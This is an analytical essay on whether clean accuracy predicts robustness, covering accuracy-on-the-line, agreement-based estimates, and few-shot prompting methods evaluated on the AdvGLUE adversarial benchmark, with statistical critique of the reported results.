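The second criticism is that averaging over a whole dataset can hide examples on which the correlation is reversed. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recorded which shifted examples each of several hundred or several thousand models got right, then searched for a subset on which models with higher clean accuracy did worse. In CivilComments, a dataset of online comments that models must label as toxic or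 not, clean and shifted accuracy were positively correlated on the full set of about 53,000 shifted comments, but the correlation was −0.3 or lower on a subset of 25,000. For chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 on the full set and −0.60 on a subset with 77% of the images.

Salaudeen and colleagues searched with one group of models and checked the result on another, to guard against finding a negative correlation just by searching hard enough. They also found that random subsets kept the positive correlation and that subsets of the hardest examples had a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone does not explain the reversal. The search did not always succeed. In PACS, a set of drawings and photographs, it found a negative correlation for only 6% of the examples.

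These results don't refute the original finding, which was narrower than some later uses of it. Miller and colleagues limit their conjecture to particular shifts and to models trained in the ordinary way on the reference data, and they state explicitly that not all shifts produce a linear trend. The preprint on averaging says the positive correlation is "often" an artefact, while the published abstract says only that it "can be" one.

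The usefulness of a benchmark where shifted accuracy follows clean accuracy depends on what the developer wants to know. High average accuracy on new comments does little to show whether a toxicity filter relies on the names of religious groups. But if the developer wants to estimate the filter's overall accuracy on next month's comments, and has reason to think they will resemble the benchmark, the trend is useful even if it hides groups of comments for which the trend is reversed. Datasets without the trend are good for studying failures, but a developer who uses only those datasets cannot estimate how common such failures are in ordinary use.

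### Estimating shifted accuracy without labels

Fitting the line normally takes labelled data from the new source, and anyone with enough labels could measure the classifier's accuracy directly. Baek and colleagues found a way to do without these labels by using the agreement between models. Agreement is the share of inputs to which two classifiers give the same label, whether right or wrong, so measuring it doesn't require the correct answers.

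Across hundreds of neural networks, they found that when clean and shifted accuracy lie on a line, clean and shifted agreement also lie on a line with almost the same slope and intercept. When accuracy doesn't follow a line, agreement doesn't either. A developer can therefore proceed as follows:

1. Train several models on the labelled data.
2. Measure how often each pair agrees on clean inputs and on unlabelled inputs from the new source.
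3. Fit a line to these agreements on the probit scale, and check that it fits well.
4. Use the slope and intercept to convert each model's clean accuracy into a predicted shifted accuracy.

For CIFAR-10.1, the agreement line has a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. A clean accuracy of 95% gives $0.857 \times 1.645 - 0.205 = 1.205$, which corresponds to 88.6%. The line fitted with labels gave 87.9%, so the two estimates differ by less than a point. On datasets where the line holds, the average error was two points or less. On Camelyon17, $R^2$ was 0.26 for accuracy and 0.23 for agreement, so the developer would have had the low agreement $R^2$ as a warning.

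Nobody has fully explained why the two lines match. The match appears only for neural networks, not for other methods that follow the accuracy line, such as random forests.

Language models fine-tuned lightly from the same pretrained network tend to make the same mistakes, so they agree too often on the new data and the method predicts too small a drop in accuracy. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) compares three ways of making such models differ: starting the new output layer from different random values, shuffling the training data, and training on different subsets of it. Only the random output layers reliably made the two lines match. For models trained on SQuAD and tested on Reddit passages, the average percentage error of the predictions was 3.5% with random output layers, 9.6% with shuffled data and 13.9% with different subsets. For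 models trained on MNLI and tested on SNLI, the errors were higher, at 11.7%, 15.4% and 15.5% respectively.

Prompt-based fine-tuning adds no new output layer, so a developer with a few-shot prompted classifier would need another source of variety. One option suggested by the same experiments is to fine-tune several language models with different pretraining. The two lines also matched for such mixed groups on language tasks, although the experiments mostly used models with an added output layer and much more training data than a few dozen examples per class.

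## Few-shot classifiers tested on adversarial versions of their tasks

Nookala and colleagues ask whether clean accuracy also predicts how well few-shot classifiers do on adversarial inputs. They conclude that it is a poor predictor for LM-BFF, which lost a larger share of its accuracy than a fully trained model did, and that adding unlabelled text or using several prompts reverses this. Their results show that few-shot methods with nearly the same clean accuracy can differ a lot in accuracy on adversarial examples. The comparison with full training is much weaker evidence, because the fully trained model's scores probably come from a different set of adversarial examples.

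### Five training methods on one language model

The adversarial inputs come from AdvGLUE, a counterpart to GLUE. Wang, Xu and colleagues (*Adversarial GLUE*, 2021) built most of it with automated attacks, which altered GLUE examples until surrogate models, the stand-ins for the models tested later, got them wrong. They then kept the altered examples that people still labelled as before. Some changes are as small as a typo, such as "oriignal" for "original" in a film review.

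For the main comparison, Nookala and colleagues trained ALBERT-xxlarge with four few-shot methods, using 64 examples per class, and tested it on the ordinary GLUE evaluation sets and on AdvGLUE. Classic fine-tuning on all the labels serves as the upper bound. The table gives averages over the six evaluations, in per cent.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Reported relative drop |
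|---|---|---|---|
| Classic fine-tuning, all labels | 91.7 | 59.3 | 35.3 |
| Classic fine-tuning, few-shot | 66.2 | 50.9 | 23.1 |
| LM-BFF | 81.4 | 51.3 | 36.9 |
| iPET | 80.8 | 58.1 | 28.1 |
| PET | 78.6 | 57.2 | 27.2 |

The relative drop is the share of clean accuracy that a classifier loses on adversarial examples. For iPET, it is $(80.8-58.1)/80.8 = 28.1\%$. Nookala and colleagues chose this measure to capture how much the adversarial accuracy would surprise a developer who had seen only the clean score.

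A developer choosing a few-shot method by clean accuracy would pick LM-BFF. It is 15 points more accurate than few-shot classic fine-tuning on clean data, but only 0.4 points more accurate on adversarial examples. iPET is 0.6 points less accurate than LM-BFF on clean data but 6.8 points more accurate on adversarial examples. Clean accuracy does correctly predict the best and worst methods on adversarial examples, since full training ranks first and few-shot classic fine-tuning last on both measures.

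The separate tasks are less orderly. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then adversarial accuracy.

| Evaluation | Classic, all labels | Classic, few-shot | LM-BFF | iPET | PET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 95.2 / 66.8 | 85.6 / 56.2 | 94.0 / 54.1 | 93.4 / 65.9 | 93.4 / 61.7 |
| QQP | 92.3 / 56.4 | 75.0 / 57.2 | 80.1 / 46.2 | 79.4 / 59.6 | 73.7 / 59.3 |
| MNLI matched | 89.3 / 51.8 | 52.3 / 37.7 | 76.7 / 47.1 | 76.1 / 60.3 | 74.6 / 55.6 |
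| MNLI mismatched | 89.9 / 44.2 | 53.5 / 41.6 | 78.3 / 40.1 | 77.3 / 47.2 | 75.7 / 44.8 |
| RTE | 88.4 / 73.0 | 56.9 / 53.3 | 78.1 / 58.8 | 74.2 / 58.1 | 72.5 / 54.0 |
| QNLI | 95.3 / 63.8 | 76.8 / 59.6 | 81.4 / 61.5 | 84.6 / 57.4 | 81.6 / 67.9 |

LM-BFF has both the best clean score and the worst adversarial score of the few-shot methods on SST-2, as does iPET on QNLI. But on RTE, LM-BFF is the best few-shot method on both measures, so unlabelled text and extra prompts don't help on every task. On QQP, the result also depends on the metric. By F1, the fully trained model falls from 89.5 on clean inputs to 32.4 on adversarial ones, the worst adversarial result of the five methods, while LM-BFF falls from 75.6 to 46.1.

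Nookala et al. contrast their findings with earlier studies by Liu et al. and Awadalla et al., which found prompted models more robust to natural distribution shifts. They warn that prompting may serve ordinary users better but leave a system more open to attack. The contrast is less direct than it sounds because the earlier studies compared models at equal clean accuracy, whereas LM-BFF's clean accuracy here is ten points below the fully trained model's.

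### More labels, larger models and other encoders

Nookala and colleagues then tested LM-BFF on SST-2 and matched MNLI while varying the number of labeled examples, the size of ALBERT, and the encoder (the pretrained language model they fine-tuned). The relative drops below are calculated from their accuracies.

| Model and labels per class | SST-2 clean | SST-2 adversarial | Drop | MNLI clean | MNLI adversarial | Drop |
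|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT-xxlarge, 16 | 92.6 | 56.5 | 39.0 | 69.1 | 49.1 | 28.9 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge, 32 | 93.2 | 55.3 | 40.7 | 75.2 | 49.9 | 33.6 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge, 64 | 94.0 | 54.1 | 42.4 | 76.7 | 47.1 | 38.6 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge, 128 | 94.2 | 58.8 | 37.6 | 80.8 | 51.7 | 36.0 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge, 256 | 94.7 | 63.1 | 33.4 | 83.2 | 53.6 | 35.6 |
| ALBERT-base, 64 | 85.6 | 34.2 | 60.0 | 52.5 | 32.9 | 37.3 |
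| ALBERT-large, 64 | 88.0 | 36.4 | 58.6 | 61.2 | 39.5 | 35.5 |
| ALBERT-xlarge, 64 | 89.3 | 45.7 | 48.8 | 67.4 | 39.3 | 41.7 |
| BERT-large, 64 | 89.8 | 29.9 | 66.7 | 57.8 | 35.5 | 38.6 |
| RoBERTa-large, 64 | 93.5 | 58.8 | 37.1 | 77.5 | 53.5 | 31.0 |

As the number of labels per class increases from 16 to 64, clean accuracy on SST-2 rises from 92.6% to 94.0%, while adversarial accuracy falls from 56.5% to 54.1%. On MNLI, clean accuracy rises by 7.6 points and adversarial accuracy falls by 2.0 points. These falls could be due to chance, because the adversarial scores with 16 labels have standard deviations of about five points. Still, a developer looking only at the clean scores would have had no reason to expect adversarial accuracy to stay flat or fall. Adversarial accuracy clearly rises only once there are at least 128 labels per class.

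The main comparison uses 64 labels per class. Of the five label settings, this one gives LM-BFF its lowest adversarial accuracy and its largest drop in accuracy on both tasks. With 256 labels per class, the drop on SST-2 is nine points smaller.

Increasing the number of labels from 16 to 256 slightly reduces the relative drop from clean to adversarial accuracy on SST-2. On MNLI, the drop grows from 28.9% to 35.6% because clean accuracy improves faster than adversarial accuracy. Nookala and colleagues, however, report that more labels slightly reduce the drop on both tasks.

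They make the same claim about larger models, and again it holds only for SST-2. On that task, each larger version of ALBERT does better on both clean and adversarial examples, so clean accuracy ranks the four sizes in the same order as adversarial accuracy. On MNLI, the gap between clean and adversarial accuracy widens from 19.6 points for the smallest model to 29.6 for the largest. The smallest model's adversarial accuracy of 32.9% is about chance for three classes, so it had little room to drop further.

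Comparing encoders gives the clearest case of clean accuracy failing to predict adversarial accuracy. BERT-large and ALBERT-xlarge have nearly the same clean accuracy on SST-2, 89.8% and 89.3%, but their adversarial accuracies are 29.9% and 45.7%. Part of the gap may come from how Wang and colleagues built AdvGLUE, since BERT was one of their surrogate models and they kept examples that it misclassified. This can't fully explain the gap, because RoBERTa was also a surrogate, and RoBERTa-large has the best adversarial scores of the three encoder families on both tasks.

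Nookala and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa beats ALBERT because it has 34% more parameters, but by their own figures (355 million and 235 million) it has 51% more. Parameter count explains little anyway, since BERT-large has 334 million parameters and does far worse than either model. They also suggest that differences in pretraining matter, which is more plausible, but they didn't test it.

How LM-BFF compares with full training may also depend on the encoder. In Wang and colleagues' tests, fully trained RoBERTa-large scored 96.0% on clean SST-2 and 58.5% on the adversarial version, a relative drop of 39.0%. Its drop on matched MNLI was 43.4%. LM-BFF with RoBERTa-large had smaller drops, 37.1% on SST-2 and 31.0% on matched MNLI. If Nookala and colleagues had built their main comparison on RoBERTa, few-shot prompting would have looked more robust than full training on these two tasks.

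### Checking the text against the tables

Nookala and colleagues write that LM-BFF has a larger relative drop than full training on four of the six tasks. Their accuracy figures show a larger drop on only three (SST-2, QQP and RTE), or two if we judge QQP by F1. The claim that LM-BFF is less robust than full training therefore depends on the average drops, which differ by 1.6 points (36.9% for LM-BFF and 35.3% for full training).

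The text makes a second miscount, in the opposite direction, by reporting that few-shot classic fine-tuning drops less than LM-BFF on five tasks when it does so on all six. The text is correct that iPET drops less than full training on five tasks and PET on four, though iPET's advantage is only about a point or less on SST-2 and QNLI.

There are smaller slips as well:

- The clean scores for few-shot classic fine-tuning average 66.7%, not 66.2%, which makes its relative drop 23.6%.
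- ALBERT-xxlarge with 64 labels has an adversarial accuracy of 47.1% on matched MNLI in three of the tables and 51.6% in the comparison of encoders. With the second figure, RoBERTa's lead shrinks from 6.4 points to 1.9.
- The task-by-task drops for full training don't follow from the accuracies printed beside them. On RTE, a fall from 88.4% to 73.0% is a drop of 17.4%, but the table gives 15.7%.

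The last discrepancy probably arose because someone read the wrong row of the table where Wang and colleagues report clean scores. All six printed drops come out right if we combine ALBERT's adversarial scores with the clean scores for RoBERTa-large. On RTE, for example, RoBERTa-large's clean score is 86.6%, and $(86.6-73.0)/86.6 = 15.7\%$. The average drop of 35.3% uses ALBERT's clean scores, so the mistake doesn't affect it.

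### Two different sets of adversarial examples

Nookala and colleagues very probably copied their full-training scores from Wang and colleagues instead of training the model themselves. After rounding, every score, clean and adversarial, matches the one Wang and colleagues published for ALBERT-xxlarge two years earlier, such as 95.18% clean and 66.83% adversarial on SST-2. The full-training row also lacks the standard deviations that the few-shot rows have.

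The study copied a published baseline, which is normal, but that baseline was measured on AdvGLUE's test set. Wang and colleagues kept the set's 4,978 examples hidden so that nobody could tune a model to them, and researchers had to submit a model for scoring. According to AdvGLUE's *Adversarial GLUE Benchmark* website, the maintainers released the test set only in January 2024, six months after the study appeared at a conference. The site's leaderboard includes ALBERT but has no entries for LM-BFF, PET or iPET.

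Until then, only the development set was publicly available for download. The *Adversarial GLUE* dataset page on Hugging Face lists 738 examples in that set, with 148 for SST-2, 78 for QQP, 121 and 162 for the two MNLI sets, 81 for RTE and 148 for QNLI. Nookala and colleagues don't name the split behind their few-shot scores. In the checklist at the end of the published paper, they state only that they used standard splits that are "publicly available for download", and give no example counts.

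The adversarial scores appear to come from the development set. Five runs on 148 sentences give 740 answers, and LM-BFF's 54.1% on SST-2 matches 400 right answers out of 740. All 12 adversarial averages for LM-BFF and few-shot classic fine-tuning also match a whole number of right answers. One match like the SST-2 score is weak evidence, because about three quarters of all one-decimal percentages fit 740 answers. Fewer percentages fit the smaller sets, and if the scores came from some other set, all 12 would match by chance only about once in 500 times.

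This is strong evidence but not proof. The study's code is in a public GitHub repository, and the evaluation script should show which file the few-shot models read.

If the few-shot models did use the development set, the study compares few-shot and full training on different adversarial examples. Wang and colleagues split the data at random, so the two sets should be similar in difficulty, but the smaller set is too small to match the larger one closely. In QQP, 41% of the development pairs are duplicates, compared with 30% of the test pairs. The 1.6-point difference between LM-BFF and full training could easily come from the choice of examples. The larger leads of iPET and PET over full training are less likely to, but those comparisons also use different examples. Comparisons among the few-shot methods avoid this problem, as long as all of them used the same file.

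The rounding also suggests that PET's scores may be averages over four single-prompt models, although Nookala and colleagues describe them as scores for the four models combined. Five runs on 148 sentences can average 61.6% or 61.8%, but not the 61.7% in the table. All six of PET's adversarial scores fit averages over four runs, and PET has four prompts. Combining models should also make results steadier, yet PET's clean accuracy on RTE has a standard deviation of 7.2 points, against 2.5 for LM-BFF. Confirming how the scores were calculated would require the code.

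### Why iPET and PET might be more robust

Nookala and colleagues attribute iPET's results to its unlabelled texts, which give the model a wider range of language than 64 examples per class can. They cite earlier work in which unlabelled data worked well in place of labelled data for training robust image classifiers. For PET, they suggest that a single model is sensitive to small changes in its input, including adversarial ones, and that combining several models with different prompts can correct the resulting errors.

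Both ideas are reasonable, but the experiment can't confirm them because LM-BFF differs from the other two methods in several ways. It puts solved examples in the input, which PET and iPET don't do. It also trains for 1,000 steps, while PET trains for 250. With eight examples per step, LM-BFF goes through the 128 training sentences of SST-2 about 62 times and PET about 16 times.

Longer training alone could produce the pattern in the table. On Teney and colleagues' tissue images, it raised clean accuracy but lowered accuracy on shifted data. On SST-2, LM-BFF's clean accuracy is 0.6 points higher than PET's, and its adversarial accuracy is 7.6 points lower. Training a single prompt without solved examples for both 250 and 1,000 steps would help separate the possible causes, but the study includes no such model.

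The remedies also have drawbacks, as Nookala and colleagues acknowledge. Unlabelled text needs no annotators, but somebody has to collect and select it. PET requires training several models and running all of them on every input. Larger models are harder to deploy, and few-shot learning is meant to avoid collecting more labels.

The closest follow-up is *SecPE* (2025), a method for combining prompts while keeping the computation encrypted. It was tested with the same ALBERT model on GLUE and AdvGLUE, with LM-BFF and PET as baselines. The combined prompts were more robust than LM-BFF, which agrees with the earlier result for PET. But the single-prompt baseline is again LM-BFF, which includes solved examples in its prompt, so the comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of using several prompts.

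Nookala and colleagues list three limits: they tested only a few representative methods, did little tuning, and used adversarial examples that predate their models. The last probably matters most. An attacker who can query a classifier or inspect its weights can search for inputs that fool it, so these classifiers may score lower against such an attacker than they did here. Nookala and colleagues defend their choice by arguing that over 90% of automatically generated attacks are invalid, while people have checked the examples in AdvGLUE. The 90% figure overstates the problem because it includes many examples that Wang and colleagues discarded only for failing to fool all their surrogate models.

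## How the choice of measure changes the verdict

Nookala and colleagues judge robustness by relative drop. By that measure, full training ranks slightly ahead of LM-BFF and well behind iPET and PET. Under other reasonable measures, applied to the same average scores, full training ranks first, third or last of the five methods. The only ranking that holds under every measure is that iPET and PET are ahead of LM-BFF. The scores are also imprecise, because the few-shot methods' adversarial accuracies probably come from only 738 examples spread over six evaluations.

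### Five measures of the same scores

Let $c$ be clean accuracy, $a$ adversarial accuracy and $g$ the accuracy of random guessing, all in per cent.

| Measure | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial accuracy | $a$ | How many adversarial examples does the classifier get right? |
| Absolute drop | $c-a$ | How many more inputs in a hundred go wrong? |
| Relative drop | $(c-a)/c$ | What share of its accuracy does the classifier lose? |
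| Error ratio | $(100-a)/(100-c)$ | How many times more often does it err? |
| Above-chance share kept | $(a-g)/(c-g)$ | How much of its lead over guessing is left? |

Guessing gets 50% on the four evaluations with two classes and 33.3% on the two MNLI sets, so the average for $g$ is 44.4%. For full training, the arithmetic is:

$$91.7-59.3=32.4, \qquad \frac{32.4}{91.7}=35.3\%, \qquad \frac{40.7}{8.3}=4.9, \qquad \frac{59.3-44.4}{91.7-44.4}\approx 31\%$$

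The same calculations for all five methods give:

| Measure | Full training | Classic, few-shot | LM-BFF | iPET | PET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial accuracy | 59.3 | 50.9 | 51.3 | 58.1 | 57.2 |
| Absolute drop | 32.4 | 15.3 | 30.1 | 22.7 | 21.4 |
| Relative drop (%) | 35.3 | 23.1 | 36.9 | 28.1 | 27.2 |
| Error ratio | 4.9 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Above-chance share kept (%) | 31 | 30 | 19 | 38 | 37 |

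Full training loses the most points and has by far the highest error ratio, but it still has the highest adversarial accuracy. Its error ratio is high because it makes so few errors on clean data that almost any increase multiplies them several times. LM-BFF has the worst relative drop, though only by 1.6 points, and it keeps much less of its above-chance accuracy than any other method.

Few-shot classic fine-tuning looks the most robust by absolute drop, relative drop and error ratio, although it gets the fewest adversarial examples right. All three measures favour classifiers with low clean accuracy. A classifier that answers at random loses no accuracy under attack, so a small drop is not a good reason to choose a classifier. Relative drop shows how far the clean score would mislead a developer, but a developer choosing between classifiers should give more weight to clean and adversarial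 accuracy.

### Correcting for guessing

The above-chance share has a simple justification. Suppose a classifier reliably gets a share $k$ of inputs right and guesses on the rest. With accuracies written as fractions, its accuracy is $k+(1-k)g$, so

$$k=\frac{\text{accuracy}-g}{1-g}$$

Dividing the adversarial $k$ by the clean $k$ gives $(a-g)/(c-g)$.

The RTE results show why this matters for weak classifiers. Guessing gets 50% on RTE, and few-shot classic fine-tuning falls from 56.9% to 53.3%. That is a relative drop of only 6%, but the 3.6 points lost are about half of the classifier's 6.9-point lead over guessing. Full training falls from 88.4% to 73.0%, a relative drop of 17%, but keeps 60% of its lead. Relative drop therefore makes few-shot classic fine-tuning look nearly three times as robust as full training, while the corrected measure favours full training.

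Correcting for chance stops making sense when adversarial accuracy falls below chance. BERT-large trained with LM-BFF scores 89.8% on clean SST-2 and 29.9% on the adversarial version, so it keeps $(29.9-50)/(89.8-50)=-51\%$ of its above-chance accuracy. A classifier that guessed on hard inputs would score higher. Accuracy can fall this low because the adversarial examples were selected for fooling other models, and a classifier with similar weaknesses will get more than half of them wrong. Wang and colleagues found that fully trained BERT did worse than guessing on every task in AdvGLUE. In the main comparison, LM-BFF is below chance on QQP, at 46.2%, which lowers its average.

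The results change little if we average the six separate shares instead of using the average accuracies. LM-BFF still comes last with 19%, and the other four methods keep between 32% and 37%.

The choice of baseline matters more. A classifier that always gave the most common answer would get about 49% on AdvGLUE's development sets but 54% on its test set, because the test set's classes are less balanced. (These figures assume the same class mix in both MNLI sets.) Full training, which was probably scored on the test set, beats this baseline by 5 points, while iPET beats the development-set baseline by 9. The same baseline gets about 48% on clean data, so on AdvGLUE full training keeps about 12% of its clean-data lead over the baseline, and iPET keeps about 28%.

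I think random guessing is the better baseline. Its expected accuracy is the same whatever the mix of classes, and the few-shot classifiers trained on equal numbers of examples per class, so they couldn't learn which class was most common. But how full training compares with iPET and PET depends on the choice of baseline.

### How well the clean score ranks the methods

A developer may need the clean score only to rank methods in the right order. Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree, from 1 when they are identical to −1 when one reverses the other.

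| Method | Clean rank | Adversarial rank | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full training | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| LM-BFF | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| iPET | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| PET | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Classic, few-shot | 5 | 5 | 0 |

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1-\frac{6\times 6}{5\times 24}=0.7$$

Only the middle three methods are out of order, which gives a correlation of 0.7. With only five methods, however, a random ordering would produce a correlation at least this high about 12% of the time. Excluding full training, which a developer with few labels can't use, lowers the correlation to 0.4.

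The correlation between clean and adversarial scores also varies widely by task. On RTE, the two rankings are identical, so the correlation is 1. On QQP, it is −0.6, because full training and LM-BFF have the best clean scores and the worst adversarial ones. The mean correlation across the six tasks is only about 0.2. For a developer with one task, the correlation of 0.7 between averages therefore probably overstates how useful the clean score is.

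### Comparing methods at equal clean accuracy

Effective robustness, which compares a model with others of the same clean accuracy, would avoid favouring weak classifiers. Measuring it here would take several steps:

1. Train ALBERT with classic fine-tuning on many sample sizes between 64 examples per class and the full training set.
2. Test every resulting classifier on the same adversarial examples.
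3. Fit a curve that predicts adversarial accuracy from clean accuracy, and check that the classifiers stay close to it.
4. Measure how far each prompted method lies above or below the curve.

Nookala and colleagues' main comparison includes only the two ends of that curve, and the two classifiers there were probably tested on different examples. We can still draw a line between them on the probit scale used for natural shifts. On that line, a classifier with LM-BFF's clean accuracy would have an adversarial accuracy of about 55%. LM-BFF falls nearly four points below the line, and iPET and PET are about three points above it. But any two points lie on a line, so we can't tell from these two whether classifiers in between would follow it.

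The study contains one exact match in clean accuracy. On SST-2, ALBERT-xxlarge with few-shot classic fine-tuning and the much smaller ALBERT-base with LM-BFF both score 85.6% on clean data, but their adversarial accuracies are 56.2% and 34.2%, respectively. This is good evidence that clean accuracy alone doesn't determine adversarial accuracy. Because both the model and the training method differ, we can't tell which caused the gap.

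LM-BFF and iPET are easier to compare because they use the same encoder and have nearly the same average clean accuracy. iPET has the smaller drop, and these similarities are why that holds however we measure it.

### How precise the adversarial scores are

A different set of adversarial examples would have given different scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as a random draw from a much larger pool. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the accuracy on the whole pool, is then

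$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

where $a$ is now a fraction and $n$ is the number of examples. If the few-shot scores come from AdvGLUE's development sets, LM-BFF's standard errors are:

| Evaluation | Examples | Adversarial accuracy (%) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 148 | 54.1 | 4.1 |
| QQP | 78 | 46.2 | 5.6 |
| MNLI matched | 121 | 47.1 | 4.5 |
| MNLI mismatched | 162 | 40.1 | 3.9 |
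| RTE | 81 | 58.8 | 5.5 |
| QNLI | 148 | 61.5 | 4.0 |

The standard error of the six-task average is the square root of the sum of the squared errors, divided by six:

$$\frac{\sqrt{4.1^2+5.6^2+4.5^2+3.9^2+5.5^2+4.0^2}}{6}\approx 1.9$$

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so LM-BFF's average adversarial accuracy of 51.3% could plausibly be anywhere from 47.6% to 55.0%. The conference checklist includes an item for example counts because small differences may not be significant on small test sets, but Nookala and colleagues gave no counts there.

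The usual interval can be too narrow on small test sets. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) report simulations in which nominal 95% intervals from 100 questions contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an alternative formula for proportions. But the difference is small for accuracies near 50%. For 36 right answers out of 78, the usual interval runs from 35.1% to 57.2% and the Wilson interval from 35.5% to 57.1%. The advice matters more for scores near 0% or 100%, and for F1, which needs a different calculation because it isn't a simple average.

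### Why more training runs don't solve this

Nookala and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.9 points for LM-BFF on adversarial SST-2. This measures how much the score varied over five training runs, all tested on the same sentences, so it need not conflict with a standard error of 4.1.

Sida Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two sources of variation. For a model $A$ answering question $x$ with random seed $\epsilon$,

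$$\mathrm{Var}_{x,\epsilon}[A]=\mathrm{Var}_x\big[\mathrm{E}_\epsilon[A]\big]+\mathrm{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_\epsilon[A]\big]$$

The first term is data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. The second is prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question. Averaging over more runs reduces only the prediction noise.

In his example, one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52. Even if each model always answers a given question the same way, its score would typically change by about five points on a new set of 100 questions, a variation that repeating the original test would never reveal.

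With five runs, variation between runs adds about 0.7 points of error to LM-BFF's six-task average. A hundred runs would cut that to less than 0.2 points but leave nearly all of the 1.9 points that come from the choice of examples. More runs are still worthwhile on some tasks, such as QQP, where iPET's adversarial accuracy has a standard deviation of 9.9 points between runs, which is larger than the error from having only 78 examples.

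### Examples made from the same source

These standard errors are probably too small, because they assume the examples are independent. Wang and colleagues often made several adversarial examples from one original. For example, a QNLI question about the population of the Dutch Republic appears in one example with a typo in the accompanying sentence, and in another with a random web address added to the question. A classifier that misclassifies the original would probably get both wrong.

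All examples made from the same original are on the same side of the development-test split, and a tenth of the originals went to the development set. RTE had 277 originals, and all its adversarial examples are altered versions of them, so its 81 development examples must come from only about 28 sentence pairs.

Survey statisticians correct for this by multiplying the variance by the design effect, $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of examples per source and $\rho$ now stands for the correlation between results on examples from the same source. RTE has about 2.9 examples per source. If the correlation were 0.5, which is only a guess, the design effect would be $1+1.9\times0.5=1.95$, and the standard error would rise from 5.5 points to 7.6.

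*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested a language model on sets of 100 mathematics problems. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the 100 problems came from only ten templates.

Resampling whole sources helps, but it still understates the uncertainty when there are few sources. Qiu found that with ten templates, nominal 95% intervals built this way contained the true score only 85% of the time. Estimating the correlation from other data worked better, and for AdvGLUE the larger test set could provide that estimate.

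### Which differences survive

The table below compares pairs of methods on three measures, allowing for the limited number of examples and the variation between training runs. It names a method only where that method leads by more than 1.96 standard errors, the usual 95% threshold. The calculation assumes that the few-shot methods used the development sets, that full training used the test set, and that examples are independent.

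| Comparison | Adversarial accuracy | Relative drop | Above-chance share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM-BFF and iPET | iPET | iPET | iPET |
| LM-BFF and PET | PET | PET | PET |
| LM-BFF and full training | Full training | Neither | Full training |
| iPET and full training | Neither | iPET | Neither |
| PET and full training | Neither | PET | Neither |
| LM-BFF and few-shot classic | Neither | Few-shot classic | Neither |

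iPET's lead of 6.8 points over LM-BFF in adversarial accuracy is about 2.3 standard errors, and PET's lead of 5.9 points is about 2.1. Both are clear but not by much. A design effect of 1.5 on every task would bring iPET's lead down to the threshold and PET's below it.

The 1.6-point difference in relative drop between LM-BFF and full training is well within the error, so it does not support the study's claim that LM-BFF's drop is worse. LM-BFF's adversarial accuracy is clearly lower, by 8.0 points. LM-BFF also keeps less of its above-chance accuracy if the baseline is random guessing, but not clearly less if the baseline is always giving the most common answer.

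iPET and PET are more robust than full training only when robustness is measured by relative drop. Their adversarial accuracies are slightly lower than full training's, though the differences could easily be due to chance, and their drops are smaller mainly because their clean scores are 11 to 13 points lower. On this evidence, a developer who already has all the labels has no reason to switch to either method for better adversarial accuracy. For a developer with few labels, the results favour iPET or PET over LM-BFF.

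A paired comparison could make the differences among few-shot methods more certain. When two classifiers answer the same examples, some examples are hard for both, and that shared difficulty cancels out in the difference between their scores. Miller gives the standard error as

$$\mathrm{SE}_{A-B}=\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2+\mathrm{SE}_B^2-2\,r\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two classifiers' results on individual examples. With $r=0$ and standard errors of 1.9 points each, the difference has a standard error of 2.7 points. With $r=0.5$, it is 1.9. This matches a rule of thumb that Sida Wang found on many language-model tests, where the error of a paired difference is about the same as that of a single score. The rule may not hold for small fine-tuned classifiers on adversarial examples, where nobody has checked it.

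Suppose, for illustration, that iPET gets 98 of the 148 adversarial SST-2 sentences right and LM-BFF gets 80. The sign test, a paired test, uses only the sentences on which the two models disagree. If iPET alone is right on 30 and LM-BFF alone on 12, chance would be a poor explanation for the difference, because 42 fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly less than 1% of the time.

A paired test needs each classifier's answers to the individual examples, which the published averages don't provide. If full training was scored on different examples, it can't be paired with the few-shot methods. Now that AdvGLUE's test set is public, someone could run all five methods on its 4,978 examples. The standard error of each six-task average would then be about 0.8 points, before allowing for examples that share a source, and a paired comparison could detect differences in adversarial accuracy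 of roughly 1.6 points.

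## Whether prompting itself makes a classifier more robust

In Nookala and colleagues' experiments, LM-BFF had much higher clean accuracy than few-shot classic fine-tuning but almost the same adversarial accuracy. By contrast, Raman, Maini and colleagues (2023), in *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust*, found that prompting left clean accuracy about the same but made classifiers harder to fool. Their result is solid for the attacks they ran, but it's less clear that the prompt itself caused the improvement. Prompting also does little to stop small models from learning misleading surface cues.

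### Same clean accuracy, different accuracy under attack

Raman and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on each of five full training sets, once with a new classification layer and once through prompts. In the prompted version, a single model fills the gap in four templates and averages the scores. They ran four automatic attacks against each trained classifier, using 1,000 test texts per dataset. One attack misspells words and the other three replace them. TextFooler, for example, swaps words for near-synonyms until the classifier changes its answer or no permitted swaps remain. It could change at most 30% of the words in a news article and 10% in other texts.

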